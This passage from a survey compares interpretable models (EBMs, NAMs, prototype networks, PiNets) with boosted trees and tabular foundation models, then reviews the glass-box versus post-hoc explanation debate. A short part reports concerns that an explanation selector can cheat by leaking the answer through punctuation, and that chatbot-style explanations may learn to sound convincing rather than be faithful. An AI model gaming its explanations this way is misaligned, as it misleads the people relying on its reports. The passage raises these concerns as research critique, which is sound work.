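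The widest survey is Doohan, Kook and Burke's *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026). They found 143 peer-reviewed papers, covering 430 datasets, that had tested a GAM and a neural network on the same real data. Neither type of model was consistently better on the three most common measures of performance. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, but their advantage narrowed over time. One possible reason for the advantage is that analysts often leave interactions out of a GAM because they are difficult to estimate with splines, whereas an ordinary network can learn them from the data.

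The review by Doohan and colleagues provides limited evidence about current models because its search ended in November 2024 and most of the neural networks in the papers it found were ordinary ones. The search terms also included "generalised additive model" but not "explainable boosting machine", so the results probably apply more to spline-based GAMs than to EBMs.

### EBMs on TabArena

A fairer comparison needs the same datasets and the same amount of tuning for every model. TabArena, a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) launched in June, comes close. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial tasks and data with quality or licensing problems. The EBM was one of the 16 original models, with a range of settings agreed with its developers. Most models run once with default settings and then with 200 random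 combinations. A "tuned" entry uses the combination that did best on held-out training data, and a "tuned and ensembled" entry averages predictions from several combinations.

The leaderboard ranks models by Elo, a rating system used in chess. If one model leads another by D points, the share of contests it should win is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 400-point lead corresponds to a 91% win rate, and the rating of a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. The figures below come from the leaderboard as Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduced it on 31 October 2026 in *TabAbax*, a report on their own foundation model.

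| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | – |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,220 | 1,476 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,411 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,400 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,359 |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,173 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 861 | 988 |

With default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM and XGBoost, much as it was in the 2019 InterpretML comparison, which also used defaults. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM but only 63 to the EBM. With each model at its best, the EBM should beat LightGBM in about 29% of head-to-head comparisons and TabPFN-3.5 in about 3%. The early claim that EBMs match boosted trees therefore holds with default settings, but not once the boosted trees are tuned and ensembled.

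The best EBM entry trails LightGBM by much more on regression than on classification. On the 38 classification datasets, the EBM is rated 1,302 and LightGBM 1,416, which gives the EBM an expected win rate of 34%. On the 13 regression datasets, the ratings are 1,150 and 1,515, and the expected win rate falls to 11%. The regression ratings are uncertain because there are so few datasets, and the error bar on the EBM's rating extends 190 points below it.

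Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a model that always loses narrowly can have a very low rating. The leaderboard also reports improvability, the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a model's error. It is 20.6% for the tuned and ensembled EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 7.6% for TabPFN-3.5. By a rough calculation, the EBM's errors are about 4% larger than LightGBM's and 16% larger than TabPFN-3.5's. Many hospitals or lenders might accept the 4% gap in return for a model they can read, but the 16% gap is harder to dismiss.

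Even these ratings may overstate the accuracy of a readable EBM. TabArena normally trains eight copies of each model on different parts of the training data and combines them, so the default entry is an ensemble. Averaging the scores of several EBMs gives another set of curves, as with NAMs, but averaging their probabilities does not, because the logit of an average is not the average of the logits. An ensemble of EBMs with different settings can also contain more pairwise terms than any one of them.

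### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained once, usually on artificial tables. Given a new table, it takes in the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels without adjusting its weights. It has no curve for each feature that could be printed, because the prediction for a loan applicant depends on the applicant's own data, the records of all the earlier borrowers, and millions of weights.

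These models have improved quickly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists limits of 1,000 rows and 100 features for the first TabPFN, and a million rows and 6,000 features for TabPFN-3.5, which has 220 million weights. The company reported in September 2026 that its model ranked first on TabArena. By the end of October, three newer entries had passed it, and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, had 1,957 points.

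TabPFNv2, one of the foundation models in the first TabArena, has 1,246 points with default settings in the same October table, almost the same as the best EBM. This score understates its ability, because it cannot run on the larger datasets and the leaderboard fills in those results. Still, in little more than a year, the best foundation models went from being a tool for small tables to leading every EBM by 600 or 700 points.

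The foundation models' gain in accuracy over boosted trees is smaller than you would expect from their ratings. *TabTune* (2025) reports a gain of 2 to 4 percentage points, with averages of 85–88% for the foundation models and 83–86% for the trees.

Some researchers have tried to make the foundation models themselves more readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the training labels:

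prediction = Σ wi yi

Here yi is the outcome of training case i, and wi is its weight. For a refused loan, the explanation would list earlier borrowers, with each one's weight and whether they repaid. Miftachov and colleagues measure the effective length of such a list by its perplexity, which equals 5 if five borrowers share the weight equally. On 55 datasets, their model was about as accurate as other foundation models.

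This is close to what ProtoPNet does with photographs, and it has the same weakness. A lender could see which past borrowers influenced the prediction and still not know what they had in common with the applicant.

### When new cases differ from the training data

TabArena splits each dataset at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere cannot assume that its patients will resemble those in the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a larger benchmark, BeyondArena, that covers this situation. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 18 of BeyondArena's 142 datasets test a model on groups absent from the training data, and 21 test it on cases later than those it was trained on.

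Foundation models are weaker on the grouped, later-in-time and large datasets, where Prior Labs acknowledges that tuned and ensembled conventional neural networks still do best. Its own foundation model matches them when tables of more than 100,000 rows are excluded. Cheng and colleagues reproduce BeyondArena rankings of 41 methods, none of them an EBM, so the rankings do not show whether additive models would compare better on these datasets.

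Dimitriadis and colleagues tested CoGA2M, a GA2M made of splines, on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets. The model uses straight-line and curved splines at three levels of detail for each feature, and the products of those splines for each pair of features. With no tuning of its settings, it ranked 11th of 29 models on regression and 7th of 32 on both binary and multiclass classification.

To create a shift, the team cut a connected region out of the middle of a dataset, trained on the cases outside it and tested on the cases inside. A search program kept moving the region to make the task harder for a simple model, usually one that predicts from the nearest training cases. The team measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. They prepared 40 datasets this way and compared CoGA2M with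 LightGBM on 22 of them. On most of the 18 they excluded, neither model could predict the missing region at all.

CoGA2M's R² fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets. The average difference was 0.247 (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488), but two datasets account for more than half of it. On one of them, laptop prices, LightGBM's R² fell by 2.74 and CoGA2M's by 0.62. The median difference, which outliers hardly affect, was about 0.12.

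The result is encouraging for additive models, but it compares only how far each model's performance fell, and a model can fall less because it started lower. It also doesn't show which property of CoGA2M helped. LightGBM's trees predict in steps, while splines continue smoothly across a gap in the data, and Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to this smoothness. An EBM is additive but built from trees, so it might not share the advantage. Smooth curves can also mislead in a gap, and some of CoGA2M's graphs had pronounced bends where there were no data.

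Missing or noisy values are a more ordinary kind of shift. When Zhao and Welsch removed values or added noise on three classification datasets, FlagGAM lost less AUC on average than the other models. A missing value triggers none of FlagGAM's cut-offs, so it adds nothing to the score.

### The number of graphs behind the accuracy

CoGA2M uses every possible pair of features, and versions without pairs did worse on every dataset tested. The median TabArena dataset has 17 features, which form 136 pairs. An EBM uses only some of the pairs. Its default was ten pairs in 2023 but is now five per feature, or 85 pairs for 17 features. Adding the 17 single-feature curves makes 102 graphs, nearly twice as many as in the pneumonia model.

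Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects to the graphs as well as to their number. The heat maps of an EBM are often so irregular that an expert cannot tell whether they make sense. His bivariate additive model (BAM) therefore consists of a few pairwise terms, each limited to a single hill or valley:

term = a × exp(−d² / 2)

The height a is negative for a valley. The distance d is from the centre of the hill to the case, and the hill can be wider in one direction than in another. Training determines each term's two features and its shape.

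A model of survival on the Titanic needed only three terms. For one passenger, the constant was −0.010 and the terms added 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, giving a logit of about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. Almost all of the logit came from the second term, which lowers the prediction most for older passengers in third class.

Koike compared a 15-term BAM with EBMs on six datasets. The table shows results for four of the datasets and the number of graphs that each model's settings imply. The diabetes figures are AUCs, so higher is better. The others are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

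| Dataset | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with default pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire | 99.8 (13 graphs) | 66.0 (15 graphs) | 49.4 (78 graphs) |
| California housing | 0.550 (8 graphs) | 0.589 (15 graphs) | 0.462 (36 graphs) |
| White wine quality | 0.698 (11 graphs) | 0.721 (15 graphs) | 0.667 (66 graphs) |
| Diabetes | 0.829 (21 graphs) | 0.824 (15 graphs) | 0.831 (126 graphs) |

The accuracy gained from extra graphs varies widely between datasets. On bicycle hire, adding 65 heat maps halves the EBM's error, and BAM achieves about two-thirds of that improvement with 15 graphs in total. On diabetes, adding 105 heat maps raises the AUC by only 0.002, so almost anyone would do better to leave them out. On housing and wine, BAM is less accurate than an EBM with no pairs at all, so a simple hill is sometimes too limited a shape to fit the data well.

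The EBM with pairs had a slightly lower error on housing than the better of Koike's two black boxes, XGBoost and an ordinary neural network (0.462 against 0.469). On bicycle hire, the better black box had an error of 40.6, and no additive model came close. A further drawback of BAM is that its results depend on the random starting point, so another start might produce a different set of hills. Koike therefore trained each model ten times and kept the one that fitted the training data best.

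### Larger tables and photographs

Additive models can be trained on very large tables. TabArena stops at 150,000 rows, but Chang's team trained NODE-GAM on tables of up to 11 million cases in 2021. However, large tables contain enough data for a black box to learn interactions among three or more features, as the unrestricted NODE probably did on the particle physics data. More data would not close an accuracy gap caused by the additive form.

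A fair comparison on photographs uses the same backbone and cropping for both models. Chen's team did this in 2019 and found that ProtoPNet was a few percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network with most backbones. Matching an ordinary network's accuracy means little, though, if much of the evidence for a prediction comes from outside the image parts the model shows, as Tomczyk's team found in the transformer-based networks it tested. IsoPartFormer avoids most of this problem by isolating the parts, with little loss of accuracy.

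Most of these tests used the small bird dataset. FaCT lost less than three points of accuracy on ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. But FaCT relies on learned concepts instead of stored examples, so its result does not show that prototype networks would stay as accurate on a dataset that large.

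## How the two sides of the debate moved, 2020–2026

Researchers can check a model's predictions against known outcomes, but for most models they have no correct explanation to compare with a proposed one. The two sides therefore kept arguing about when an explanation counts as faithful. Rudin argued in 2019 that a glass-box model's explanation is faithful because it is the model's own calculation. From 2020 onwards, critics asked how much of the calculation such explanations cover.

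### Inherent interpretability as a claim

Jacovi and Goldberg called inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Their example was attention, a mechanism in language models that computes a weighted sum over the positions in a sentence. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in indication of which words mattered most, until later work cast doubt on whether they accurately reflected how the model reached its output.

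They also rejected a popular test of the claim, which is whether people perform a task better with the explanations. A heat map could mark random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions where punctuation is marked and make better decisions, although the map has nothing to do with how the model works. By this argument, the HIVE study measured how useful ProtoPNet's explanations were to people, and only experiments that change the pixels or the network can show whether the explanations are faithful.

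Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to pass every test, and they considered it unproductive to keep declaring methods unfaithful because of single counterexamples. They wanted researchers to measure the degree of faithfulness, which might be sufficient for one task or group of inputs and too low for another. Wolf and colleagues used a small network to prove that an enlarged map can point to the wrong corner, which is the kind of counterexample Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind. The experiments that blacked out pixels come closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, because they compared how accurate the maps were across networks and datasets.

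### Models that are only partly readable

Madsen and colleagues explain that a built-in explanation can fail because designers often constrain only part of a network, and the readable part takes its input from the unreadable part. Attention's weighted sum is easy to follow, but it adds up internal vectors instead of words. Earlier layers may have mixed information between positions, so a large weight at one word can reflect its neighbour. Neural modular networks have a similar fault. They answer a question through a readable chain of steps, such as "filter" and "find the largest number", but each step is a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

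The objection applies to ProtoPNet almost exactly as it does to attention. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) divides prototype networks into an embedding layer, a prototype layer and a prediction head. The objection applies fully to the embedding layer, which contains the backbone, and to the vectors that the prototype layer compares, but not to the prediction head, which adds up the scores.

In a NAM, the objection applies only to the inside of each small network, whose graph already shows everything the network does. The additive constraint covers every step from the input to the score, as it does in an EBM. For both models, the objection applies again if the inputs come from a black box, as when a convolutional network supplied the bird attributes for a Neural Basis Model.

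Some researchers who work on prototype networks accept the point. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) says it is misleading to call a deep prototype network more than "partially" interpretable, because nobody can tell why the network places two samples close together. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and five colleagues, including ProtoPNet's first author, had similarly distinguished partially interpretable models from fully interpretable ones, whose whole calculation people can understand. They prefer fully interpretable models for most tabular problems. For photographs, they recommend networks that let people see and understand intermediate steps, which is a more modest claim than saying that ProtoPNet's explanation is its actual computation.

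### Doubtful beliefs in both camps

According to Madsen and colleagues, the glass-box camp relies on the beliefs that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. The post-hoc camp, they say, relies on the beliefs that black boxes can be explained, however difficult that is, and that black boxes suit a wider range of tasks.

The record of post-hoc methods gives little support to their advocates' first belief. Importance scores have repeatedly looked promising and then failed tests of faithfulness, and methods presented as faithful often give conflicting explanations. Probing, which checks whether a language model's internal vectors contain information such as parts of speech, produced encouraging results until researchers found that untrained networks could score just as well.

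EBMs and NAMs are better evidence for the glass-box camp than Madsen and colleagues' examples, which come mostly from language processing. But recent results on tabular data fit their argument that glass-box models struggle to keep up because most researchers pursue accuracy first. Tabular foundation models, which put accuracy first, overtook EBMs.

Madsen and colleagues propose three other directions, all of which keep a general-purpose network and train it with explanation in mind.

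- In the first, developers train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful. For example, one program might select the important words in a review and pass only those to the classifier. But the selecting program can cheat by keeping a comma for every good review and a full stop for every bad one, so that its choice gives away the answer.
- The second makes faithfulness easy to measure. Erasure tests are hard to interpret because a model may react to a gap in its input simply because it has never seen one. Training the model on inputs with parts removed reduces this problem, and a search program can then look for the explanation that scores best.
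- In the third, the model writes an explanation along with its prediction, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues consider this dangerous without solid evidence of faithfulness. The people who write or rate the training examples cannot see how the model works, so it learns to be convincing.

The second direction is closest to recent work on prototype networks. Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers of their prototype network on isolated regions for much the same reason.

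Madsen and colleagues offer these directions as possibilities and do not expect them to replace existing approaches everywhere. They would praise a company for choosing a glass-box model, provided it also measured how faithful the explanations were.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

The most developed defence of post-hoc methods concerns science rather than decisions about individuals. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that these methods only approximate a model. He also reports a proof that widely used ones, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. But he argues that critics judge the explanations by the wrong standard.

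Critics ask how closely a post-hoc explanation matches the model that a computer has learned from data. A scientist mainly wants to learn about the true relationship in nature, and can use new measurements to test a hypothesis that the explanation suggests. Oh calls the resulting cycle of explanation, expert judgement and testing "mediated understanding". His second principle, "bounded factivity", allows an explanation to be false in some respects if its users state where it simplifies, as physicists do with idealised models.

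His main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained neural networks to detect signs of type 2 diabetes in pancreatic tissue and examined them with attention and attribution methods. The best network relied less on beta cells, the insulin-producing cells usually considered central to the disease, than on two other types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also pointed to fat cells near the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. The team then measured the distances directly and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

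Those measurements support the finding whether or not the heat maps were faithful, since even a wrong map could have led the team to look in the right place. The case therefore shows, as Oh argues, that post-hoc explanations can be useful. But it offers little to a refused loan applicant, who gets only the explanation and can't run an experiment to check it. Madsen and colleagues similarly assign built-in explanations to critical decisions and post-hoc ones to problems such as drug discovery, where laboratory tests can check the results. Oh acknowledges that he relies on one main case and gives no measurable standard for how far an explanation may depart from the model.

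He also answers Rudin by comparing post-hoc explanations to interpretable models. An explanation only approximates a black box, just as an interpretable model only approximates the world, so he argues that anyone who accepts the interpretable model has reason to accept the explanation. But someone who learns about diabetes from an explained black box depends on two approximations, because the black box must be close to the world and the explanation must be close to the black box. A reader of an EBM depends only on the model being close to the world, and researchers can use test data to measure how well it predicts.

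Oh's distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world also applies to EBMs. The pneumonia model's graph for asthma showed exactly how the model used asthma, but readers still had to treat it as a hypothesis about the world, much as Klein and colleagues treated their heat maps.

### The glass-box reply

*Interpretable Machine Learning* contains the strongest answer to Oh's paper, though it appeared earlier. Rudin and her colleagues complain that most work on explanation is done without checking whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists. If one does, researchers have no need to defend an approximation. They cite ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS as an example of the harm an approximation can do. By their account, ProPublica found that race was important in its own approximation of COMPAS and wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race, beyond any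 effect through age and criminal history.

They also make two concessions that weaken the contrast between the camps. They no longer present trust as the aim, because reading a model may give people good reasons to distrust it. And they say interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, or when a person can check and correct the output.

The reply works best for tabular data. An EBM trained on the diabetes patients' blood tests would need no separate explanation, but Klein and colleagues studied images. For images, one of the main alternatives Rudin's team recommends is a network that compares cases, such as ProtoPNet. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) defends ProtoPNet's "simple reasoning process" and says users can easily identify its faults but cannot easily fix them.

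One method makes prototype networks easier to repair by keeping the backbone and prototypes fixed and computing many last layers that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. Users can then choose one that meets their requirements without training a new network. In one study, people used the method to correct biases quickly, and the researchers also used it to simplify a skin cancer classifier.

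This kind of repair changes only the readable part of the network, and users must first recognise the fault. The stop-sign experiment showed that the built-in maps do not always reveal it.

### Explanations that construct the prediction

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, go further than Rudin in arguing against post-hoc methods. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each feature contributed, but most networks never compute such contributions, so there may be no true set of figures to estimate. This is also a problem for the idea of degrees of faithfulness, since it is unclear what an explanation would be 80% faithful to. An erasure test can still address the narrower question of how much a prediction depends on the highlighted features.

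Their requirement, explanatory alignment, has three conditions. The contributions must be part of the model, they must produce the prediction directly through a simple operation, and they must apply to features that people can interpret. They meet these conditions with a design called a PiNet, or pointwise-interpretable network:

prediction = a + Σ πi(x) zi

Here zi is an interpretable feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, and πi(x) is its coefficient, which a neural network computes separately for each input x. Suppose a is 0 and a picture has two pixels, with brightnesses of 0.5 and 1.0. If their coefficients are 6 and −1, they contribute 3 and −1, and the prediction is 2. In another picture, the first pixel might have the same brightness but a coefficient of −6, because the network computes each coefficient from the whole image.

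This could not happen in a GAM, where a given feature value always contributes the same amount. The earlier self-explaining networks, which compute Σ θi(x) hi(x), learned both the weights θi(x) and the concepts hi(x). Lobet and Chiaromonte object that this creates two black boxes where an ordinary network has one. PiNets have readable features, so only the coefficients come from a black box. The table applies the three conditions to the models and methods discussed so far.

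| Explanation | Part of the model | Directly produces the prediction | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves of an EBM or NAM | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the table's columns are |
| ProtoPNet's similarity scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| ProtoPNet's rectangles | No | No | Yes |
| SHAP values for a black box | No | No | Yes, if the table's columns are |
| PiNet's contributions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

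For additive models, requiring alignment amounts to the glass-box position. For images it is stricter, since it excludes ProtoPNet, which Rudin's team counts as interpretable. It is also less demanding than requiring a GAM, because the sum has to be readable for only one case at a time. A lender using a PiNet could show an applicant how her score was added up, but could not print a curve for late payments that would also apply to the next applicant.

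Lobet and Chiaromonte's experiments show that an aligned explanation can be meaningless. They trained PiNets to detect whether a computer-drawn picture of simple shapes contained a triangle. One version was accurate, but its decoder, which turns the network's internal features into a coefficient for each pixel, was too simple. Its explanations located the triangles barely better than chance, although the highlighted values still summed exactly to the prediction. The network had apparently computed the answer in earlier layers and spread it over arbitrary pixels.

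A decoder that preserved the layout of the picture solved most of this problem. Showing the network the correct pixels for 25 training pictures, 3% of the total, improved the explanations further. In a test on satellite images, a PiNet that learned only from the size of the flooded area in each image detected about 80% of the water, compared with about 90% for a similar network trained on maps of every pixel.

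Even when a highlight covers only the triangle, the network may have used other parts of the picture, because the coefficient at that spot can depend on pixels anywhere in the picture. The same is true of a cell in ProtoPNet's latent grid. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise this problem and propose keeping only the highlighted parts of the picture, running the network again and checking whether its predictions remain accurate. PiNets therefore need the kind of verification that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted for every built-in explanation.

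### Did anyone change sides?

Geoffrey Hinton appears on both sides of the debate. *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton*, an opinion piece on Data Science Central, reports that he dismissed the need for explainable AI, but he and Caruana are among the co-authors of the NAM paper. His co-authorship shows, at most, that glass-box models had attracted a leading researcher in neural networks, the field that produced many of the black boxes. It doesn't show that he changed his mind, since someone can oppose a general demand for explanations and still want to build a readable network.

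Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations are useful even for a model that does well on accuracy and fairness tests, because such tests cover only the faults someone has thought to measure. They cite a hospital whose hiring system accepted only people with programming experience for a job entering patient data, a requirement that no standard fairness test would have covered.

The publications of Madsen, Reddy and Chandar show a change of position more clearly than Hinton's co-authorship does. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), they said that post-hoc explanation and glass-box models both had merits. They suggested applying post-hoc methods to glass-box models, since agreement between the two kinds of explanation would support both. In 2024, the same three researchers and Lakkaraju argued that neither approach had been fruitful.

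### Who rejects the idea of convergence

Rudin and her colleagues want to keep explaining black boxes separate from building interpretable models. They argue that much of the literature confuses the two, which hides the question of when each is appropriate. They also think that explaining a black box can do harm by giving it unnecessary authority. Lobet and Chiaromonte also leave no room for compromise, because they argue that a post-hoc estimate cannot recover contributions the model never computed.

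Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, objects to the distinction between built-in and post-hoc explanations. He examined ten published schemes for classifying explanation methods and found that "post-hoc" has two meanings. It means after the prediction for methods that explain a single prediction, and after training for methods that have to be fitted to a sample of data. Some methods are neither clearly built in nor clearly post-hoc, such as a small program trained to read a network's internal vectors during the last round of the network's own training. Six methods appeared in more than one scheme, and four of those six had conflicting classifications.

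ProtoPNet illustrates his point, since it computes its similarity scores during the prediction and draws its rectangles afterwards. But the distinction still works for many explanations if it depends on whether editing them changes the model's predictions. Editing a curve in an EBM does, but editing a SHAP value changes only the report.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, reject the division into black boxes and readable models for another reason. They place models on a continuous scale of opacity, where a model's position depends on who is reading it and what they already know. They distinguish transparency, which requires only visible workings, from explainability, which requires a particular audience to understand them. A very large decision tree, for example, can be transparent without being understood.

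By this standard, the EBM for hospital readmissions was transparent but not explainable, and a doctor might have understood more from the short list of one patient's largest terms than from the full model. Sokol and Flach doubt that any post-hoc method suits every model, because each depends on many design choices that have to fit the case, and they do not conclude that post-hoc explanations are generally better. They want researchers to judge explanations by how much the intended readers understand, which may differ between a data scientist, a doctor and a patient looking at the same graph.
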